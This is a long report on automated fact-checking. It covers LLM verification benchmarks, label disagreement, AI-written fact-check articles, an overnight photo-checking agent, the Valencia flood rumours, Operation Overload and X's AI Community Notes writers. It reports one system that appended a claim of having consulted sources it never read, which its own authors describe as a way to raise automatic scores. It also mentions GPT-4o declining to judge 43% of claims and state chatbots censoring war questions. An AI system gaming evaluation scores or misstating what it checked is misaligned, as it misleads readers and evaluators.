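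Letting the models reason at length before answering hardly helped, and web search helped only moderately, even though PolitiFact's articles were online. Giving the models summaries of PolitiFact's own checks raised macro F1 by 233% on average.

Those summaries are leaked evidence by Glockner and colleagues' definition, since they exist only because PolitiFact had already judged the claims. The experiment shows that a chatbot can report a published verdict when given the right article, which is useful for the many claims that politicians repeat. It does not test how well a model would judge a claim that nobody had checked. The low scores without evidence are partly due to the labels, because a model that calls a claim "false" when PolitiFact called it "mostly false" is marked wrong for a difference of degree.

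Saju and colleagues covered more languages, testing five LLMs, now old, on 61,514 claims in 30 languages that fact-checkers had judged between 2007 and 2024. GPT-4o was the most accurate at 73% but declined to judge 43% of the claims. The 73% must exclude the refusals, so it judged about 42% of all claims correctly. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, was right 63% of the time and refused only 10%, so it judged about 56% of all claims correctly. Which model is better depends on whether a refusal is a nuisance or a sensible precaution.

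All five models made more mistakes on claims worded as facts than on those worded as opinions. An LLM had sorted the claims into these two groups and classified 60% as opinions, although all of them came from fact-checkers. The finding is awkward for newsrooms because claim detectors select for factual wording, where these models made more mistakes.

### When experts disagree about the verdict

A program's score also depends on how certain the correct answers are. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), specialists with fact-checking experience looked up whether individual claims extracted from chatbots' answers about politics were true. Their agreement (alpha) on about 300 claims was 0.39, far below the 0.83 they reached when classifying the type of source an answer cited.

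The specialists' low alpha of 0.39 overstates their disagreement because only 20% of the test claims were unsupported. If each specialist marked about that share as false, they would agree on 68% of claims by chance, and this alpha would mean they agreed on roughly 80%. Even with web access, they still disagreed on about one claim in five. An AI judge built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, which could also search, reached a macro F1 of 0.69 against the final human labels and was better at confirming claims than at refuting them.

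Finding the evidence and deciding whether it is enough probably cause more disagreement than reading it. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,913 claims from LLM answers to questions about rumours on Japanese social media, such as whether calling an ambulance is free. They fixed a reference date, because the answers to 46% of the questions can change over time, and allowed evidence only from an approved list of websites. When two more people judged 50 of the claims with the relevant passage in front of them, all the labels agreed for 94%.

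The same seems to hold for programs. The six LLMs that Niwa and colleagues tested did worse when they had to find the relevant source among several pages, and the gap between the best and worst model tripled. All six were also less accurate on claims that answered the question directly than on supplementary details, so an overall score overstated their accuracy on the claims that mattered most.

Models also disagree with each other. Lenz, a fact-checking company, asked five leading models to place 1,000 claims from its users on a five-point scale from true to false. They did not reach a consensus on 63% of the 997 claims that all five judged, and on 23% the two verdicts furthest apart differed by at least two points. Most of the disagreement was about the middle of the scale.

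Researchers also define the labels differently. The table shows what happens to a claim that the available sources neither confirm nor contradict.

| Benchmark or system | Label for an unsettled claim |
|---|---|
| FEVER, AVeriTeC, and Niwa and colleagues | Not enough information or evidence |
| RealTiCheck | Not supported |
| CoVer | Refuted |
| NewsBench | True |

Wilde and colleagues told their specialists to reserve "false" for clear contradictions, which protects chatbots from unfair criticism. Zhang and colleagues made CoVer lean towards "false" in doubtful cases to avoid endorsing rumours. Both choices are defensible, but a score on one test is a poor guide to performance on the other, and a newsroom that adopts a system will also get its way of handling doubtful claims.

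### Writing the article

*DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (Truong and Tian, 2026) describes the entry that came third of nine in that year's article-writing task. The program removed pages with no useful text from the fact-checker's documents, selected the most relevant sentences from the rest, and had a small LLM, Llama 3.1 8B, write an article leading to the verdict the organisers supplied.

The organisers averaged four scores: whether the article agreed with the professionals' version, whether its citations were accurate, whether it cited all the sources it should, and how much of the supplied evidence it covered. Truong and Tian's program averaged 0.428, against 0.272 for the organisers' baseline. Over 90% of that difference comes from evidence coverage, where the program scored 0.902 and the baseline 0.329.

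Part of the increase came from how they handled citations. If the model mentioned a source's file name without citing it properly, a second program added the citation at the end of the article. A closing sentence included the pages removed at the start and stated that the writer had consulted them but could not access them. Truong and Tian describe this as a way to raise the automatic scores and note that it does not show any engagement with the sources. In a published article, the closing sentence could be untrue, because a page might have been accessible but off the subject.

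Better programs do not yet match professional writing either. Truong and Tian describe QRAFT, an earlier system in which one LLM agent plans the article, another writes it and a third edits it by asking questions. QRAFT beat several other programs on automatic measures, but professional fact-checkers preferred articles written by people.

Unsupported additions are especially dangerous in a fact-check. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard of models summarising documents they were given. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI added something the document did not support in 6.5 to 19.2% of cases, and newer models did not consistently do better than older ones. An editor would have to compare a generated article with its sources line by line, which uses up some of the time the program saved.

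### Eighty-two photographs overnight

*Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, November 2026) is much more optimistic. Mike Caulfield, who has built automated fact-checkers for about eight years, describes adjusting an AI agent on a couple of hundred examples and then running it unattended overnight on 82 new photographs from X.

One picture showed two children in a shop, supposedly Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez buying the video game *San Andreas* in 2004. The agent found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said they first met around 2009. It also noticed green Xbox copies of the game behind the boy and found that the Xbox edition came out in June 2005. Another picture showed the wrestler and actor John Cena walking in a red dress. The agent traced it to a 2023 press photograph taken on a film set, in which he wears a checked miniskirt. It matched the two pictures by the paper in his hand,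 a truck's taillight and a white car in the background.

Caulfield calls the checks brilliant and expects all fact-checkers to be supervising work of this kind by the middle of 2027, though he says the results need human validation. Many of the 82 checks relied on older fact-checks of the same or a similar picture. He rightly considers this normal, since much of a fact-checker's work is finding earlier checks.

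Caulfield's examples answer part of Glockner and colleagues' objection. The agent established where a picture came from and used the original to refute the caption, something they had found missing from the systems of 2022, though their count left out images. The Xbox detail is evidence against the claim, and the agent did not need an earlier fact-check to supply it. One convincing case is enough to show that an agent can do this, and Caulfield gives several.

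The report cannot show how often the agent is wrong, because Caulfield built the agent, read its output and chose the examples himself, and he gives no error rate. A reader who does not open all six links in a confidently worded paragraph can easily miss a wrong date. Even if an independent reviewer had gone through all 82 checks and found no mistakes, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the agent errs in fewer than about 3.6% of cases. The difference between an error rate of 0.1% and one of 3.6% is large for a newsroom that publishes verdicts about named people.

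The controlled studies have the opposite strengths. DeVerna, Saju, Wilde and their colleagues counted errors over hundreds or thousands of claims, against answers that others had fixed beforehand. But most of the models they tested are older than those available in November 2026, and many had only one attempt to judge a bare sentence, using a scale whose middle labels people also dispute. Their error rates therefore don't show how often an agent that can search for hours would fail. The agent's best results, in turn, don't refute the studies' findings about disputed labels or claims judged without supplied evidence. Photographs may also suit an agent better than political statements do, because an original picture often exists and settles the matter once found, while a claim that a policy has made a country poorer has no such original.

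Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for human verification from scratch. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that generating a false article with an LLM cost between 3 and 169 times less than having an AI agent check it, so whoever produces the falsehood still has the advantage.

A test of Caulfield's agent could follow the design that Arya and colleagues used for text. Someone other than the developer would collect photographs less than a day old, and professionals would check them without seeing the agent's answers. Another fact-checker would settle disagreements. The agent's errors could then be counted separately for previously debunked pictures and new ones.

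## Political disinformation that claim detection misses

Even if software found every factual claim in the campaign messages it checked and judged each one correctly, voters could still come away with false beliefs. Some messages mislead people without stating anything false, and others never reach the software. Some people make false claims in the hope that fact-checkers will find them. The table sorts the main limits by cause.

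| Limit | Cause | Could better models remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| True statements that mislead | Programs check what a sentence states, but readers also believe what they infer from it. | Partly. A model can find missing context or write out the inference, but the speaker can deny having meant it. |
| Framing | No evidence settles which description of a fact is the right one. | No |
| Narratives | Many posts that support a false story contain nothing to check. | Partly. A model can group the posts, but a verdict still needs a claim. |
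| Floods of planted claims | Programs score each claim separately, and the planted ones look urgent. | Mostly |
| Speech, video and poorly served languages | Developers have too few examples and tools. | Mostly |
| Private messages | The software has no access to them. | No |
| State outlets that imitate fact-checkers | Governments control who issues the verdicts. | No |

### Misleading people without a false claim

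A candidate for mayor could attack the present mayor with four messages, none of which contains a false statement:

- **A selective truth:** "Burglaries rose by a third in March." They rose from nine to twelve, and fell over the year as a whole.
- **An insinuation:** "The mayor's brother bought a house three weeks after the council signed the road contract." Both events happened, but they had nothing to do with each other.
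- **A framing:** "The mayor makes hard-working families pay for strangers' lunches." He is describing free school meals.
- **An image:** a genuine photograph, without a caption, of the mayor laughing beside a man whom a court later convicted of fraud.

A claim detector should flag the burglary figure, and a simple verification program would find it correct. A better program would also look up the figure for the year and choose a label such as AVeriTeC's "cherry-picking". Better models can solve much of this problem, but someone still has to decide whether a month, a year or a decade is the fair comparison.

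The sentence about the house contains two true claims, and voters will infer a third, that the mayor's family profited from the contract. Linguists call such an inference an implicature. The candidate can withdraw it without contradicting himself, for example by adding that he sees no connection between the two events. An LLM could write out the implied claim and a fact-checker could then investigate it, but evidence about the house would not show that the candidate meant it.

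The school meals scheme exists and taxpayers do fund it, so the factual part of the third message is true. The rest is a choice of words. A parent who calls the same scheme "lunch for every child" disagrees with the candidate about values. A good detector would flag neither description, so the limit here comes from what counts as a claim.

A detector that reads only text would get nothing from the photograph. An image model could identify the two men. An agent like Caulfield's could find out when and where the picture was taken, and all of its findings would be accurate. The fakes among Full Fact's 112 checks of possibly AI-made content showed things that had not happened, but this picture is real and only the impression it gives is false.

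### The vaccine stories that nobody flagged

In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how much such material mattered during the Covid vaccination campaign. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), they started from the premise that a post changes behaviour on a large scale only if many people see it and it persuades them. They estimated persuasion and exposure separately, then combined them.

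*Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen, 2025) measured persuasion through randomised experiments with 18,725 participants. The experiments used headlines from 130 stories about vaccines, some from mainstream news and some known misinformation, and participants were asked whether they intended to get vaccinated. Another group rated the headlines on qualities such as plausibility and political leaning. The only quality that reliably predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was bad for people's health. This held whether or not the headline was true, as CIDRAP's *Study* notes.

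The researchers then used such ratings and language software to predict the effect of 13,206 links about vaccines that Facebook users widely viewed between January and March 2021. They took the number of views from Facebook's data.

| | Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation | Vaccine-sceptical links that they had not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.7 million, or 0.3% of the 2.7 billion for all vaccine links | Hundreds of millions |
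| Estimated fall in vaccination intentions per American user | 0.05 percentage points | 2.28 percentage points |

The second effect is about 46 times the first, although a flagged link did more damage per view. The flagged links had a small total effect because they received few views, about one for every 27 of Facebook's roughly 233 million American users. False claims lowered intentions by about 1.5 points in the experiments, and dividing that by 27 gives a rough estimate of 0.06 points, close to the published figure.

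The most viewed link was a Chicago Tribune article whose headline began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine". It had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who saw the headline probably never opened it.

A claim detector would easily have picked out that headline, which reports a death, a date and an official investigation. The mistake would have come at the verdict, because every part of the claim was true. Readers needed to know how many such deaths to expect by chance. If two people in a thousand die in an ordinary year, about 77 in every million will die in any given fortnight, vaccinated or not. A ranking based on audience and possible harm should have put the story near the top of a fact-checker's list, and the fact-checker could then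 have added that context. Claim detection can therefore detect some messages of this type, but a system that only looks for falsehoods will miss them.

The 46-fold ratio comes from predicted effects on what people said they intended to do, and the researchers describe as exploratory their estimate that up to three million more Americans could have been vaccinated. The data covered links but not photographs, videos or text that people posted directly. Unflagged links were also not necessarily true. Websites with low credibility ratings received 5.1% of the views, seventeen times the share of the flagged links, and some of their stories were probably false claims that no fact-checker had reached. Facebook also showed posts less often once fact-checkers had rated them false, which may partly explain why the flagged links had few views.

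Rand recommends that editors ask whether a headline is likely to mislead readers, as well as whether it is false. A program could estimate this, much as the researchers' software did, but it would be predicting readers' reactions instead of checking claims. A platform that demoted posts by predicted effect alone would also hide accurate warnings about a vaccine's side effects, because suggesting harm lowers vaccination intentions whether or not the harm is real.

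### The hidden dead of Valencia

A narrative is a storyline that many separate claims support and that survives when any one of them is refuted. In *Narrative monitoring and argument-checking*, Ramos, Jiménez-Cruz and Hernández-Escayola (2026) trace one such narrative through the records of the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, whose foundation led the research project behind their commentary.

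On 29 October 2024, flash floods in eastern Spain killed more than 230 people. Water filled the underground car park of the Bonaire shopping centre in Aldaia, near Valencia, and nobody could search it for several days. On 1 November a member of the public asked Maldita.es about 44 bodies said to be there. The next day the organisation recorded a forwarded WhatsApp message that called the place a cemetery. Before searchers could get in, people circulated figures that rose from 86 bodies to 258, more than 800 and then 1,000.

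On 5 November the head of the national police confirmed that searchers had found no victims in the car park. People who believed the story then alleged that at least 200 children were among the dead, that refrigerated lorries had removed the bodies at night, and that officials, rescue workers, forensic staff and journalists were all hiding the truth. They cited unnamed police officers, divers and soldiers. Because the story now accused officials of lying, believers would take any official denial as confirmation.

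The table gives five invented posts of this sort. The middle column is based on annotators' definitions of a factual claim, and real programs might differ on the harder cases.

| Invented post | Would a detector flag it? | What could a fact-checker do? |
|---|---|---|
| "They have taken 300 bodies out of the Bonaire car park." | Yes, because it gives a number, a place and a past event. | Refute it with the results of the search. |
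| "Refrigerated lorries left the shopping centre at three this morning." | Yes | Perhaps confirm it, since shops have spoiled food to remove after a flood. |
| "My cousin is a soldier there and he has orders to keep quiet." | Probably not under Full Fact's scheme, which sets personal experience aside | Very little without the cousin's name |
| "If nobody died, why won't they let us look inside?" | Doubtful, since it is a question, though it assumes that somebody is blocking access | Find out who closed the site and why. |
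| "Rest in peace, all of you they will never count." | No | Nothing |

A fact-checker who works through the detector's list will refute the first post but may have to mark the second "supported", which would make the story more believable. The last post contains no claim, but it conveys the whole story to anyone who has heard the rumour.

Better models can help with part of this. An LLM given a description of the rumour could probably assign all five posts to it. Maldita.es already does something similar, which Ramos and colleagues call narrative monitoring. Readers' questions, social media posts and forwarded messages go into a platform that uses AI to group related claims and plot how often each one appears over time. Staff received 13,000 messages in seven days, four times the usual number, and could watch the story turn from body counts into a cover-up and prepare for its next version.

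### Checking the argument

Maldita.es combined monitoring with argument-checking, which examines how people get from a premise to a conclusion. One argument was that 700 cars were trapped in the car park, so there must be about as many bodies. Even if the number of cars were right, this would not follow, because drivers can leave their cars. Another argument treated the lack of proof that there had been no victims as proof that there had been some. In *Developing a procedure for argument checking*, Plug and Wagemans (2025) think software could help by identifying the type of argument and suggesting critical questions about it.

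The organisation phrased its counterarguments as questions that people could reuse in conversation. For example, if hundreds had died, where were the families reporting them missing? This is a strong argument because it identifies a consequence of the story that people can check. Whatever officials hid, hundreds of deaths would have left hundreds of missing people with names and relatives.

The second question was whether hundreds of people from rival parties, the army, the police, the press and the mortuaries could keep such a secret. Maldita.es relied on a probabilistic model by David Grimes, under which a conspiracy of this size would collapse within weeks. This was weaker evidence in the first few days, before that time had passed. Believers also thought the secret had already leaked, supposedly through the unnamed soldiers and divers.

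Ramos and colleagues propose that fact-checkers verify urgent claims first, monitor narratives at the same time, and prepare arguments against recurring reasoning. They acknowledge that there is little direct evidence for argument-checking on its own, but cite research in which exposing fallacies and manipulation changed conspiracy beliefs more than factual rebuttals did, and other work showing that people prompted to reason share less false information. Their account of Valencia shows how to use the method but does not measure whether it changed anyone's mind there.

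The method also brings fact-checkers closer to judging opinions. "The authorities are hiding hundreds of bodies" is a false factual claim, but "The authorities cannot be trusted" is an opinion that many people could reach after the floods for other reasons, including the slow and patchy official information that Ramos and colleagues blame for the rumours. A program that groups posts by theme may put the two together. Maldita.es's list of fallacies also includes the slippery slope, with the example that more tragedies will be hidden in future unless people expose this one. That is poor reasoning, but a warning about the future is not a falsehood, and ministers use slippery slopes too. Fact-checkers who examined only the arguments of a government's critics would repeat the selection problem of the two senators, this time in choosing arguments.

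Ramos and colleagues also hope that maps of narratives will keep the authorities better informed and perhaps limit the loss of trust in institutions. But a fact-checker who works to preserve trust in an institution takes a side in any dispute about that institution's honesty. An article in Diplomatic Courier goes much further and proposes campaigning with AI "narrative anticipation engines", which would forecast how hostile narratives might develop and write messages against them before they emerge. According to Cardiff University's *Facing the Truth*, fact-checkers have already been moving from short-term work on single claims towards long-term investigations that involve some advocacy.

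This difficulty comes from giving verdicts on things that are not claims, so better models would not remove it. Fact-checkers can reduce it by distinguishing "this is false" from "this does not follow", and by asking the same critical questions of official statements.

### Claims made for fact-checkers to find

Claim detectors would easily find the output of Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign also known as Matryoshka, and its operators want fact-checkers to find it. *Operation Overload* (Atanasova, Lesplingart and colleagues, 2024), a report by the Finnish company CheckFirst and the research group Reset Tech, describes how the campaign works. The operators make a fake, such as a video with a well-known broadcaster's logo or a photograph of graffiti that nobody painted. They post it on Russian-language Telegram channels and then on websites aligned with the Kremlin. Accounts on X send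 it to news organisations and ask them to check it. Finally, people posing as concerned citizens email fact-checkers links to the earlier posts.

The researchers collected 221 such emails from 20 organisations, the oldest from August 2023, and found that accounts on X had targeted more than 800 organisations. The senders, who posed as concerned citizens, wrote only from Monday to Friday and not on Western bank holidays. When a journalist at the German outlet Correctiv replied with an assessment of the stories, the sender asked whether as many people as possible could see the journalist's work, evidently because the operators thought even a refutation was useful publicity.

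The researchers found 250 articles by fact-checkers and other media about roughly 50 of the fakes, including dozens about some individual stories. They inferred that the operators wanted to spread the claims, exploit cautious verdicts such as "partially true", and keep fact-checkers away from more important work. The articles show much duplicated effort, but not how many hours it took or what those organisations would otherwise have checked.

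A ranking program is vulnerable to this because the signals it relies on are easy to fake. The claims accuse famous people of serious wrongdoing, they appear on several platforms at once, and members of the public keep asking about them. A program that scores each claim separately would rate many of them as urgent, but one that also compared senders, logos and layouts could group them into a single entry. Better software could therefore solve most of this problem.

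Fact-checkers solved much of the problem without new software. SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE* describes how newsrooms in Croatia, Montenegro and Serbia did so. A Croatian fact-checker said that her colleagues at first took the operation's emails for genuine enquiries, then noticed the suspicious attachments and Telegram links. A Serbian newsroom recognised the same dramatic vocabulary in message after message. Fact-checkers warned one another, passed examples to the investigators, ignored later emails and trained younger staff in digital security, partly because they feared that a link might one day carry spyware. The title of an analysis by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, *Operation Overload’s underwhelming influence and evolving tactics*, also suggests that the operation had limited effect. SEE Check's evidence comes from a few newsrooms' accounts of their own experience,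 and the emails had not seriously disrupted the Montenegrin newsroom even early on.

CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* (2024), a September update, found that the operators had continued despite being exposed and were turning to the American presidential election. The summary of CheckFirst's third *Operation Overload* report lists over 700 further emails and nearly 600 different fakes. Many of the fakes were made with AI, and together they impersonated more than 180 people and institutions. The summary advises journalists not to report on an isolated fake without naming the campaign behind it.

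The operation was still running in 2026. *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* (Smirnova and Meyer, 2026), a report by the German research organisation CeMAS, documented 141 videos about German state and local elections between 30 June and 28 August. That is more than two a day, faster than Full Fact produces checks on all subjects combined. A newsroom that answered every video would have time for little else. But ignoring them all is risky because one may reach a real audience, so editors still have to judge which videos are likely to do so.

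### What the software never receives

Maldita.es received the forwarded WhatsApp message about Bonaire because somebody passed it on. Fact-checkers cannot search encrypted chats, and better models will not change that. This limit protects other people's private conversations, so most people would not want it removed.

Tiplines are the usual substitute. Hive Mind's *Monitoring digital threats to information integrity with AI-supported tools* finds that they produce better material with more context than automated collection, but that their coverage is limited and depends on how many people take part. The 13,000 messages about the floods partly reflect how many Spaniards know Maldita.es. In a country without a well-known tipline, the same rumour might go almost unrecorded. Public posts can also be hard to collect, because platforms can charge heavily for access and change the terms without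 warning.

Recorded speech is less of an obstacle than it was, because software can transcribe it. During the floods, people played an audio recording millions of times in which a crying woman or man, supposedly a sergeant in the military emergency unit, said that at least 200 children had been found dead. Transcription would recover that claim but lose the crying that made it convincing. Video can also contain unspoken claims. A broadcaster's logo in the corner of a fake report implies that the broadcaster made it, which a fact-checker can refute with one phone call to the newsroom. A program that reads only the transcript would miss this claim, but one that also analyses the picture could catch it.

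Fact-checkers work in far more languages than Full Fact's tools cover, and detectors lose accuracy in languages absent from their training data. Machine translation and better multilingual models should narrow that gap. Claim matching and verification will probably still lag behind detection in places where nobody has published earlier fact checks or official statistics to draw on.

### Governments that run their own fact-checkers

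The last steps of automated fact-checking depend on reliable verdicts and sources. *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* (Asmolov, 2026) describes how authoritarian states have imitated fact-checking for their own purposes. In Russia, the War on Fakes project and its Telegram channels endorse claims that fit the official account of the war in Ukraine and dismiss others as manipulation. Lapsha.Media, another state-backed site, invites users to send in their own analyses of supposed fakes. During the pandemic, the Coronafake project collected reports that contradicted official casualty figures. Russia also sponsors a Global Fact-Checking Network, whose name resembles that of the established International Fact-Checking Network.

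Some of these outlets use true findings to support false conclusions. Fact-checkers linked to the Iranian government cited AI-altered images of protests as evidence that the protests were staged. An honest fact-checker would agree that the images were altered, and a verification program would correctly label that claim "supported", but the label would not show that the conclusion is false.

A claim-matching program that treats any article laid out as a fact check as reliable could return a state outlet's verdict as the answer to a dissident's claim. Developers can restrict the archive it searches, for instance to organisations that have signed the International Fact-Checking Network's code of principles, such as Maldita.es. This filter is sensible, but it relies on another organisation to decide whom to trust, and someone would still have to decide that even if models were more capable.

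The models themselves are a further concern. Asmolov cites journalists' tests in which the Russian chatbots GigaChat and YandexGPT heavily censored questions about the war in Ukraine, and reports that China's DeepSeek avoids sensitive topics in Chinese politics. American models have also given distorted answers to political questions in Chinese. He argues that if each country builds its own fact-checking on its own model, the systems may produce incompatible verdicts. He acknowledges that the evidence so far is partial. The head of the Russian state news agency TASS has said that the Global Fact-Checking Network uses AI to identify false information, but Asmolov treats this as a statement of intent, not proof that such a system works.

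Asmolov proposes that AI systems stop judging what is true and instead separate verified facts from contested interpretations, showing the assumptions behind each side's account. This would suit disputes over framing, such as the one about school meals, which has no correct answer to find. It would handle the Valencia story badly if the hidden bodies appeared as one perspective among several. Asmolov wants to avoid that by keeping a separate category for what evidence can verify, but somebody must still decide what goes into it, and a government could control that choice as easily as it now controls a verdict. He presents the idea as a research agenda, and its effect on readers remains largely untested.

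### How much still depends on false claims

Many campaigns do use plain falsehoods and repeat them. Two claims made up 88% of the messages about the car park that Maldita.es charted during November 2024, and seven less common variants accounted for the rest. A matching program that recognised just those two claims would have linked most of the messages to an existing fact check. In Germany, Smirnova and Meyer found false accusations of murder, corruption, fraud or addiction against 53 politicians from five parties. Claim detectors are designed to find specific, harmful and checkable claims like these.

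The 88% overstates the case somewhat, because the count covers only messages that contained one of the claims. Posts like "Rest in peace, all of you they will never count" would be left out, and nobody knows how many there were.

Some campaigns also mix checkable claims with opinions. Before Spain's general election of 29 November 2026, the Matryoshka network spread videos in the style of major media, according to The Insider's *Russia’s Matryoshka bot network launches new campaign ahead of Spanish general election* (2026). The network blamed aid to Ukraine and sanctions on Russia for the supposed collapse of European economies, which fact-checkers can compare with growth figures. It also told viewers that elections could not improve matters, which is a political opinion even when spread in bad faith.

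Tracking works less well when operators replace their claims instead of repeating them. Three fake videos with The Times of Israel's branding alleged frauds by Ukrainians in Israel, worth over $30 million in the first, $1.8 million in the second and $2 million in the third. A program that matches claims only when every detail is the same would treat these as three new claims and send each to a fact-checker. If it ignored the sums, it would recognise one recurring story but might also attach the old verdict to a report of a real fraud.

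## Whether finding claims helps to control misinformation

The argument that software for finding and ranking factual claims helps to control misinformation has five premises:

1. Much of the harm that misinformation does comes from false beliefs, and identifiable claims produce those beliefs.
2. Fact-checkers can check far fewer claims than they find, so their choice decides which falsehoods anybody corrects.
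3. Fact-checkers who work from a ranked list choose better claims than they would without one.
4. A published check makes the beliefs of the people who read it more accurate.
5. Somebody with influence over what people see or hear acts on the check.

The argument works only for falsehoods to which all five premises apply. If each premise held for 70% of harmful falsehoods, independently of the others, all five would hold for about 17%. Software that helped with one harmful falsehood in six would still be worth having, but most of the harm would continue.

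### How much harm false claims do

Americans estimate that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation. In a *Nature* review, *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue that actual exposure is much lower. Alarming figures often omit the total amount of content people saw. Posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 presidential election, but they made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. Around the same election, untrustworthy websites received 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites.

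Exposure is also very uneven. During and just after the 2016 campaign, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposure to links from dubious websites. According to Budak and colleagues, heavy consumers of such material often seek it out. Most of the studies behind these figures classify whole websites, so they count accurate articles on bad sites as misinformation and miss false articles on good ones.

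The review also finds little evidence that social media cause wider problems such as polarisation. In one large experiment, some Facebook and Instagram users saw posts in chronological order for three months instead of the order the platforms' algorithms chose. Their political attitudes did not measurably change. But the experiment varied the order of posts, so it is weak evidence about how a particular false claim affects someone who believes it.

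Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2024), in *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored*, reject the arguments that misinformation is too rare to matter and that it has no causal effect on politics or behaviour. They worry that policymakers will conclude they can safely ignore misinformation. Ecker and several of the same researchers made a similar case in a *Nature* commentary, which Scientific American reported as calling online misinformation a "bigger threat to democracy" than people think. van der Linden, Ecker and Lewandowsky (2024), in *Misinformation is a threat to society*, argue that its effects are clear and measurable.

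Allen, Watts and Rand's study of vaccine links on Facebook supports part of each position. The flagged links had little total effect, while unflagged stories sceptical of vaccines had a much larger one, so the dispute is partly about what counts as misinformation.

Low average exposure to misinformation can hide serious harm, as the "Pizzagate" attack showed. Budak and colleagues accept this, and want platforms to be accountable for what the heaviest consumers see, where they think the risk of harm is greatest. But people who seek out false stories are unlikely to read a fact-check, so claim-finding software may help least among those with the most exposure.

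The review by Budak and colleagues gives more support to monitoring politicians and broadcasters, as Full Fact does, than to searching social media for obscure posts. They regard politicians and the mainstream media, especially television, as a key route by which falsehoods reach large audiences. The evidence that exposure to false content is low comes mostly from the countries where platforms try hardest to reduce it. Budak and colleagues expect people outside the United States and Western Europe to see more, because platforms make less effort there. In 2020, Facebook spent 3.2 million hours finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content, and only 13% of that time went to countries other than the United States.

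### Whether checking is still scarce

If AI agents can check every claim, there is little purpose in ranking claims by how much they need checking. Caulfield's agent, which checked 82 photographs overnight, makes this objection more plausible than it was a few years ago. The largest test of this so far is on X, where volunteers propose short corrections called Community Notes and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note under a post only if enough raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Since September 2025, X has also let outside developers' programs, called AI Note Writers, propose notes.

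The busiest of these programs belongs to X's own Community Notes team. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report its activity over 28 days of June 2026 in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. The table shows what happened to the posts in its largest feed, all of which users had questioned in some way, for example by asking X's chatbot Grok whether they were true.

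| Stage | Posts left | Why the others dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| In the feed | 682,889 | |
| Kept by a ranking model | 116,649 | The model predicted that raters were unlikely to accept a note on them. |
| AI drafted a note | 76,787 | The AI saw no need for a note or found no adequate source. |
| AI submitted a note | 8,981 | Other models expected raters to reject the draft. |
| X showed the note | 946 | Raters disliked it, disagreed about it or did not rate it enough. |

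The AI could draft notes for tens of thousands of posts, but only about one draft in eighty led to a visible note. Some of the other posts may have received one later through a smaller feed. The raters' time was the limiting factor. A note effectively needs ten ratings before X will show it, and 54% of the notes still awaiting a decision had fewer than ten. X therefore sets a daily quota for each AI writer, which rises from 50 notes to 500 as more of the writer's notes succeed.

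AI notes have nevertheless used raters' time more efficiently, though that time is still in short supply. Between September 2025 and March 2026, raters supplied 304 ratings for every AI note that X showed, compared with 908 for every human one, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*.

In a newsroom, editors review the verdicts, and errors are more serious because the organisation publishes each verdict under its own name. A program that checked 20,000 claims a day without review and got 1% of them wrong would publish 200 wrong verdicts a day, more than a hundred times Full Fact's entire daily output of articles. Even an unpublished mistake can spread. In October 2025, a proposed Community Note wrongly claimed that an MSNBC video of a protest in Boston dated from 2017. X never approved the note, but screenshots of it circulated, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on them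 in a tweet that he or his staff later deleted, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025).

Unnecessary checks also waste readers' attention. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters who found fault with a note marked it "not needed" more often if AI had written it (36.6% against 25.7%). The AI had often taken a joke or an opinion literally and corrected it. Claim detection is meant to prevent that mistake, and easier verification makes it more common if a program checks everything it finds.

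Readers can also ask a chatbot about a claim. Watt and Riedlinger (2026), in *The collapse of trust in facts*, cite a study of some 130,000 posts from the 2025 Israel–Iran conflict, in which Grok often failed to tell real footage from AI-generated footage. In one case it called a fabricated video of a damaged airport genuine. Newer models probably do better. But people who believe a claim won't ask about it, so they will see a check only if someone else chooses the claim and shows them the check. The choice of claims therefore still matters, although limited research time is no longer the main reason for it.

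### Whether ranked lists improve the choice

Almost all the evidence for ranking software concerns how well programs reproduce people's labels or how much fact-checkers like using them. Very few studies compare using the software with choosing claims unaided. Liu and colleagues' slider study had no group that worked without a list, and Full Fact's figures on the use of its tools also lack such a comparison.

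The closest measurement from live use comes from X's ranking model, which predicts whether a post will get a note that raters accept. It uses features such as the post's wording, its views and replies, and its author's history. In June 2026 the model discarded 83% of the posts in the largest feed. Before this cut, the feed contained 73.4% of all the posts on X that received an accepted note from a human writer, and afterwards it contained 55.8%. The model therefore kept about 76% of these posts, four and a half times as many as a random cut of the same size would have kept. This is a large gain for a reader with limited time, but the cut also removed about a quarter of the posts in the feed that human writers successfully corrected.

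The model is optimized for agreement among raters, which is not a measure of harm. Raters from opposing camps seldom agree on a note about a bitterly disputed political falsehood, so a model trained on their decisions will learn to pass over such posts. Its training data also includes notes proposed by X's own AI writer, which had used the model to help choose its posts. These results show that a ranked list can save effort when the target is clear, but not that fact-checkers who use one will choose the claims that matter most.

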